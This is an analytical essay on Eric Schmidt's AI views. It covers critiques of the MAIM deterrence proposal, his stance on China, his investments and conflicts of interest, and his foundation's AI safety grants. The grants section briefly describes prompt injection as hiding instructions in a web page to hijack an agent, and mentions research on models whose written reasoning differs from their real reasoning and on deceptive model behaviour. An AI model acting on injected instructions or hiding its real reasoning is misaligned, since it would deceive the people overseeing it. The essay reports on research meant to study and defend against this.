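Wildeford and Delaney expect s to fall because developers could spread training across many sites, move data centres underground and rebuild what attackers destroy. MIRI doubts that s is high even now, since a developer whose training run has gone wrong can return to the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both sides carried on more slowly. Abecassis had not seen an exercise in which attacks stopped AI development, although he admits his sample is limited.

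In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that protecting a project against all this would take time and money away from research. They add that MAIM is worth having even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because it could slow a reckless state, push it towards less risky methods and expose its intentions.

This is reasonable, but a much smaller claim than the original. Deterrence succeeds only if the racing state gives up. If that state expects only a delay and thinks the winner will dominate the world, it may well keep going. A delay helps the rival only if the rival uses the time to catch up or negotiate.

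A falling s is also dangerous in itself. If a state begins building underground data centres that will cut s from 0.5 to 0.3, its rival has reason to attack now, because an attack won't be worthwhile later. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if better security stopped cyberattacks and other sabotage from working, MAIM would depend on threats to fire missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

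### What would an attack cost?

Fear of retaliation might make C too high for MAIM to work. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If that fear raised C from 8 to 12, the rival in the example would no longer attack, even if s were 0.5. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

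Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that governments will come to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. Opinion could change in that way, but the outcome of sabotage depends on how the target reacts, and a government that has just lost its most valuable data centres is unlikely to accept that the attack was self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite a nuclear threat to show that vague red lines work, but the same threat would help to protect American data centres from a Chinese cyberattack.

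Rendall and colleagues take a middle position, which seems the most plausible. Drawing partly on Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. If they are right, the threat is weak early in a race and strongest when there is least time left to negotiate.

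### How much would the rival lose?

A state whose rival reaches superintelligence first may lose less than Schmidt and his co-authors suppose. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and thought it could probably steal a leading model if it wanted to. They also expect nuclear forces to survive, in which case a state with superintelligence still couldn't attack a nuclear power without risking its own cities.

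Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a few months' lead could become decisive if one state automated its research first. That depends on whether automation would accelerate progress, which nobody knows. But this uncertainty matters less than it seems, because L also includes the harm from loss of control. A rival could be confident that its missiles would survive and still fear a system that nobody could stop.

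For the same reason, promises can offer only limited reassurance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest ways for the United States to convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its models behave. They admit that a promise made today may not bind a country that later becomes overwhelmingly powerful, though they think partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. In the example, restraint lowers L, but not to zero.

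### The nuclear comparison

Schmidt had been comparing AI with nuclear weapons since at least 2022, but the comparison makes MAIM look sounder than it is. Under mutual assured destruction, striking first gains nothing, because the victim keeps enough weapons to strike back. MAIM works only if a first attack succeeds. Mazarr says that it therefore "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War standoff.

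Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from its nuclear model and say that the comparison was only a teaching aid. MAIM rests on preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't require a state's weapons to survive a first strike, or the victim to know who attacked it. This answers several of Wildeford and Delaney's objections to the comparison, but it also removes the best reason for expecting MAIM to be stable. Iran is not an encouraging precedent either. It had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so C was far lower than it would be between the United States and China. The United States also did attack, so the threat alone had not been enough.

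*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and claims that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. This is too strong as a general claim, because every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium, though the players may have to act partly at random. The more serious concern is that the equilibrium could involve frequent attacks.

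### Alternatives, and the odds

Under MAIM, Hendrycks and Schmidt want AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack so that states hold back. In 2026 several researchers proposed the opposite, making the projects less vulnerable. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would have the United States disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, without restricting the pace of progress.

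Which side is right depends largely on which danger one fears most. If it is a war caused by panic, lowering s makes sense, because a state then gains little by attacking. But if it is loss of control, protecting every data centre prevents outsiders from stopping a project that is going wrong. Mazarr's case for resilience relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country pulls decisively ahead.

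In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely it is that MAIM accurately describes the world. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and raising or lowering each by ten points changes the result to 39% or 15%. Even 39% is far from the 2025 proposal's position that MAIM already describes the world, and Delaney treats whether the standoff would last as a further question.

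### Time to react

MAIM works only if AI improves fast enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to respond. MIRI says self-improving AI might move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of fully autonomous research and superintelligence.

The evidence so far favours Hendrycks and Khoja on timing. Anthropic said in June 2026 that AI still needed people to develop its successor, and if a leading model takes about six months to build, a rival has time to notice the next one coming. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents' crucial role in building AI is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. But these points all concern research that AI assists, and research without people might go much faster.

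The same evidence makes the red line look worse, because AI's share of the work is growing with no obvious point at which a rival should object. Schmidt added to the confusion by using "self-improvement" loosely, announcing that it was under way only a month after proposing to deter it. He presumably didn't mean that China had grounds to sabotage American data centres, but a Chinese analyst would have had trouble telling that from his remark.

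## Criticism over China, defence and investments, and his funding of AI safety

Critics have treated Schmidt as a China hawk for years, but MAIM is an odd proposal for a hawk because it would leave American data centres open to Chinese sabotage. Fortune (2020) wrote that he and some politicians appeared to be "stoking fears about China's dominance" to create a sense of urgency, and noted that he had money in AI start-ups and a huge holding in Alphabet. This combines two charges that need different evidence: that he cares more about beating China than about safety, and that he profits from what he recommends. A third complaint is that he promotes AI while warning about it.

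### Rivalry with China

In March 2023 Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop developing their most advanced systems for six months. Schmidt opposed the pause because "it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In the same interview he said that concerns about AI "could be understated", since large models, as they grow, develop behaviour that nobody understands. He also feared "a race to the bottom" in which companies release products without knowing what they are doing. He wanted the industry to agree on guardrails quickly, and thought a government response would be clumsy because so few officials understood the technology.

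Schmidt rejected the pause even though he believed the danger might be worse than people said. This is the best evidence that competing with China matters more to him than that danger.

The strength of his reason depends on the size of the American lead and on whether Chinese companies would have paused too. He later estimated that the lead was still one to two years in about 2024 or 2025. If it was at least that long in 2023, a six-month pause that China ignored would have shortened it by no more than half. That would have been a real loss, but the United States would have stayed ahead. The letter also called for a pause at every laboratory, including those outside the United States. Schmidt assumed that China wouldn't pause, and he was probably right, but he treated this as settled rather than as something to negotiate.

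In August 2025, Schmidt and Selina Xu, who studies China and AI at his family office, published an op-ed in The New York Times. SFist (2025) gives its title as "Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America". They wrote that it was "uncertain how soon artificial general intelligence can be achieved", a line New Savanna (2025) also quotes. They worried that Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for AGI was alienating the public and distracting the industry from uses of the technology it already had. They thought China was far less concerned with surpassing humans and more interested in putting AI to work, so the United States risked falling behind.

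The op-ed is compatible with Schmidt's forecast of AGI in about six years, since someone can expect AGI that soon and still think it foolish to neglect useful tools until then. But his emphasis had shifted quickly. A month earlier, he described superintelligence as the industry's great prize and electricity as the main obstacle to it, according to Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail*.

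The op-ed is harder to reconcile with his arguments about racing. If China isn't trying hard to build AGI, an American pause would have helped China less than he feared in 2023, and there is less of a race for MAIM to deter. Schmidt could reply that China might change course if it saw the United States getting close, and that its intentions are hard to observe. But in that case, the op-ed's contrast between the two countries is a weak basis for policy.

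Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* treated the op-ed and other articles from that month as signs that a once coherent American view of AI and national power was crumbling. That seems too strong in Schmidt's case, because he still measured American success by whether the country stayed ahead of China.

By 2026 Schmidt thought America's lead over China in AI had shrunk. On 1 July the Ukrainian news site ZN.UA reported on his public discussion with the economist Alan Blinder, under a headline that quoted him as saying China was only half a year behind. On 22 October, at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco, he again put the gap at about six months. He expected most countries to end up using Chinese models, and said China was ahead on cost and on how quickly it put AI to use. He added that China was not America's enemy and that the competition was not zero-sum.

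China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026) reports the October remarks. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious reason to repeat the friendly parts and leave out any criticism. The July report supports the six-month figure, but China Daily is the only source for the conciliatory remarks, though they are consistent with Schmidt's support for talks with Beijing since his time at the NSCAI.

On these numbers, Schmidt's objection to a pause is stronger than it was in 2023, because a six-month pause would now use up the whole lead. But losing the lead matters less if China isn't an enemy and both countries can gain. His 2026 remarks are a better argument for limits that both countries accept than for an American race or pause.

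Rivalry with China determines which safety measures Schmidt will accept, rather than simply overriding safety in his thinking. He supports restraints that would also bind China, such as MAIM or promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, and opposes those that might bind only the United States. This rule is defensible, but he rarely mentions its drawback. Agreements with China could take years, and the rule lets American companies carry on in the meantime.

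### Investments and advice

While Schmidt chaired the NSCAI, he invested in the industry that the commission wanted the government to fund. Five months after his appointment he invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight, according to Slashdot's extract from an October 2022 investigation by CNBC. He made several more direct investments in AI start-ups during his term. One critic told CNBC that this was "absolutely a conflict", but CNBC also wrote that there was no indication he had broken any ethics rules or done anything unlawful, according to Newsio's repost of the report. The commission was meant to consist of people from the industry.

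Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary, arguing that federal conflict-of-interest rules applied both to the NSCAI and to the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that Schmidt had also chaired (Office of Senator Warren, 2022). Companies he had invested in had won multimillion-dollar Pentagon contracts. According to her office's press release, she wrote that his investments and the lack of public disclosure created the appearance of "influence-peddling and profiteering". "Appearance" is the right word, because showing that Schmidt had profited from his advice would require tracing a particular contract to a particular recommendation.

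EPIC, an American privacy group, complained that the government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure, which was far longer than those of his fellow commissioners on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). EPIC also objected to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor to the NSCAI that Schmidt's own fund paid for, and which published a blog post describing protective AI regulation as "virtue signaling".

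The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, accused Schmidt of warning officials about China's AI industry, often in Cold War terms, while pursuing personal and business connections with it. It also reported a request for NSCAI staff to help find people for him to meet privately, although the rules barred him from using staff time for personal purposes. If this is accurate, it was a misuse of his position. His pursuit of these connections would also make hostility to China a less likely explanation for his views, so the charges about money and China partly weaken each other.

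Schmidt has since founded a drone company, first called White Stork and later Swift Beat, which develops AI-guided drones for Ukraine. In July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced an agreement with Swift Beat for hundreds of thousands of drones. The NSCAI opposed a ban on autonomous weapons before the company existed, so the company can't have motivated that position. But Schmidt now has a direct interest in governments buying such weapons, and anything he writes about the future of war should disclose that interest.

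He also has an interest in data centres, which in this case he mentioned himself. "I have a data-centre business now, so I know the numbers," he told Blinder, in ZN.UA's Ukrainian version. He put the cost of one gigawatt of capacity at about $50 billion and recalled telling Congress that the American technology industry would need another 90 to 100 gigawatts by 2030. At that price, the buildings and equipment would cost $4.5 trillion to $5 trillion.

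His most valuable known stake in an AI start-up is probably in Anthropic. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that he owned around 1% of the company (*Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that he had put tens of millions of dollars into Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, when the company was worth $461 million. He has also invested in Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs.

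Anthropic named Schmidt as an investor in that $124 million round but has not confirmed the size of his stake or how much he paid, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Puts Eric Schmidt's Anthropic Holding at Around 1%* (2026). Bloomberg could not establish whether he had sold any shares. Schmidt declined to comment, and his spokesperson would not comment on the record for Osmonbekov's *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (2026).

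The $20 billion in that headline was based on an expected valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic. The company was actually worth around $1.1 trillion on 20 November 2026, the day after its shares began trading, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If Schmidt still held 1%, his stake was worth about $11 billion that day, which would add roughly a fifth to the $57.5 billion fortune that Bloomberg had estimated without it.

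A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true. That justifies checking the claim more carefully, but it isn't evidence that the person disbelieves it. Evidence of insincerity would include private remarks that contradict the public ones, or warnings that start and stop as the person's investments change. The complaints from Warren and EPIC concern contracts and disclosure, not whether Schmidt believes what he says.

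Schmidt's financial interests don't explain his change of mind very well either. He held Alphabet shares when he dismissed fears about AI and reportedly had a huge holding in 2020, so he stood to gain from the industry's success long before he began warning about its risks.

The Anthropic stake is harder to rule out as an influence, because Schmidt bought it between the telephone analogy and the London warning. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety. An investor worried about AI might well choose such a company, so the 2021 investment could be an early sign that he took loss of control seriously. But he may simply have seen a talented team at a good price, and his warnings now help a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals. His other investments fit a commercial motive slightly better, since Mistral is best known for open models, whose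 misuse is harder to stop.

Schmidt's recommendations deserve more suspicion than his warnings. Telling people that AI might kill them advertises how powerful the products are, but it is at best an indirect way to raise the value of AI companies. Opposing a pause, leaving the guardrails to industry and asking Congress for tens of billions of dollars all directly help his investments.

MAIM is an exception, because it would expose data centres that Anthropic depends on. Unplugging self-improving systems would hurt Schmidt's investments even more. He has raised that possibility in general terms, but naming a system that a company should switch off would be a much better test of his sincerity.

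### Warning and promoting

Students loudly booed Schmidt when he gave the main commencement speech at the University of Arizona on 15 May 2026. The boos began when he linked AI and automation to rapid changes in the job market, according to University Herald's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026). They booed again when he said, "The question is not whether AI will shape the world. It will." He called fears about machines taking over and jobs disappearing "rational", but urged the graduates to steer the technology rather than reject it.

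The booing is a poor measure of what students thought of his argument. Organisers had planned the protest, partly over a matter unrelated to AI, and flyers had urged people to boo as soon as he took the stage. Still, the crowd reportedly got louder whenever he described AI as an opportunity, so AI was probably one reason for the booing.

Two months later, Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026) gave the opposite description of Schmidt. It presented an op-ed he had written with Xu as a sign that opinion was turning against the industry, and described him as "walking a fine line".

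In November, shortly after American voters had shown how much many of them disliked AI, and especially data centres, Schmidt was promoting the technology again. He complained to Axios that the industry talked about "all the negatives" and did "a terrible job of marketing our benefits". Eric Hal Schwartz replied in TechRadar that millions of people had used ChatGPT and Gemini themselves, and could appreciate the benefits while still being unhappy about other aspects of AI.

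Schwartz has the stronger argument. Advertising doesn't help someone who objects to the noise or water use of a data centre next door. Schmidt himself had told Blinder in July that data centres shouldn't be near cities, because they bother people, and shouldn't use much water. Those changes would probably do more for the industry's reputation than better marketing.

Schmidt can warn about AI and promote it without contradicting himself. If AI might cure diseases and might also help somebody start a pandemic, an honest speaker will mention both. Schmidt, though, rarely says how to weigh the benefits against the risks. He takes the concerns much more seriously than he did in 2016, but his audience still can't tell how large a risk he would accept for the benefits.

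A related objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and surveillance. Critics usually direct it at the industry or at AI safety campaigners in general rather than at Schmidt by name. For instance, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made it in March 2023 against the letter calling for a pause, which Schmidt opposed for quite different reasons. The objection has some force in his case, since his best-known warnings are about terrorists, new pathogens and runaway systems. But it holds only if attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other, and the research he funds covers both.

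### Funding for AI safety

Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences in 2024. In February 2025 it announced the first grants of its AI Safety Science programme, which totalled $10 million across 27 projects, or about $370,000 each. Schmidt describes loss of control more plainly in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) than in most of his interviews, as the risk that AI systems will "act in ways that contradict human values and interests".

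The recipients include people with very different views, from Bengio, who fears AI could cause human extinction, to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety contributed computing power, and OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models.

Some of the funded work addresses current problems. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists projects on privacy and on defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Another project tests whether the reasoning a model writes down matches its real reasoning. If it doesn't, reading it offers little protection against loss of control. In a separate 2025 call, *AI Safety Science*, Schmidt Sciences sought research on models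 that reason through many steps before they answer, including ways to use those steps to make them safer.

The 2026 round, called Science of Trustworthy AI, is more ambitious and covers some of the problems that make "unplug it" an incomplete answer. Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more for larger projects, lasting one to three years. It asked why models come through safety training with goals that fail in unfamiliar situations or under pressure. It wanted tests that predict how a model will actually behave, and methods that change what a model learns rather than just what it says. It also asked how people can oversee AI whose work they can't check, and what happens when many AI systems interact.

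Applications closed on 17 May, and Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants over the summer. Its *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* lists selected news up to 28 October 2026 but no awards from this round, so the round's total size is unclear.

Schmidt Sciences also ran two smaller calls for proposals in 2026. One offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. The other, run jointly with Google DeepMind and several other funders, offered up to $1 million for research on large numbers of interacting agents, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

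In July 2025 Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project, a coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute later put the project's total funding at £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants. Schmidt Sciences is one of many backers, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, so only part of that money is Schmidt's.

This funding is some evidence that he means what he says, because research into why safety training fails does little to promote AI. The evidence isn't strong, since AI companies can use the results and the funding costs him little. The first round came to less than a tenth of one percent of an $11 billion stake in Anthropic. The company's shares fell from about $97 to $85 on its second day of trading, which would have cut the value of a 1% holding by about $1.5 billion, or 150 times what Schmidt Sciences gave the 27 projects.

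That comparison is a little unfair, because shares are not cash and a field with few trained researchers couldn't put billions of dollars to good use at once. His other giving is a better comparison. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to a programme on AI and the humanities and $26 million to climate researchers. It also committed up to $20 million to eight scientists it calls Polymaths. The maximum of $2.5 million each is nearly seven times the average grant in the first safety round. By this measure AI safety was not an especially high priority for him, even though Schmidt Sciences said in 2025 that funding for the field fell far short of what it needed. The 2026 round could change that, since twenty grants of $5 million would come to $100 million, ten times as much as the first round.
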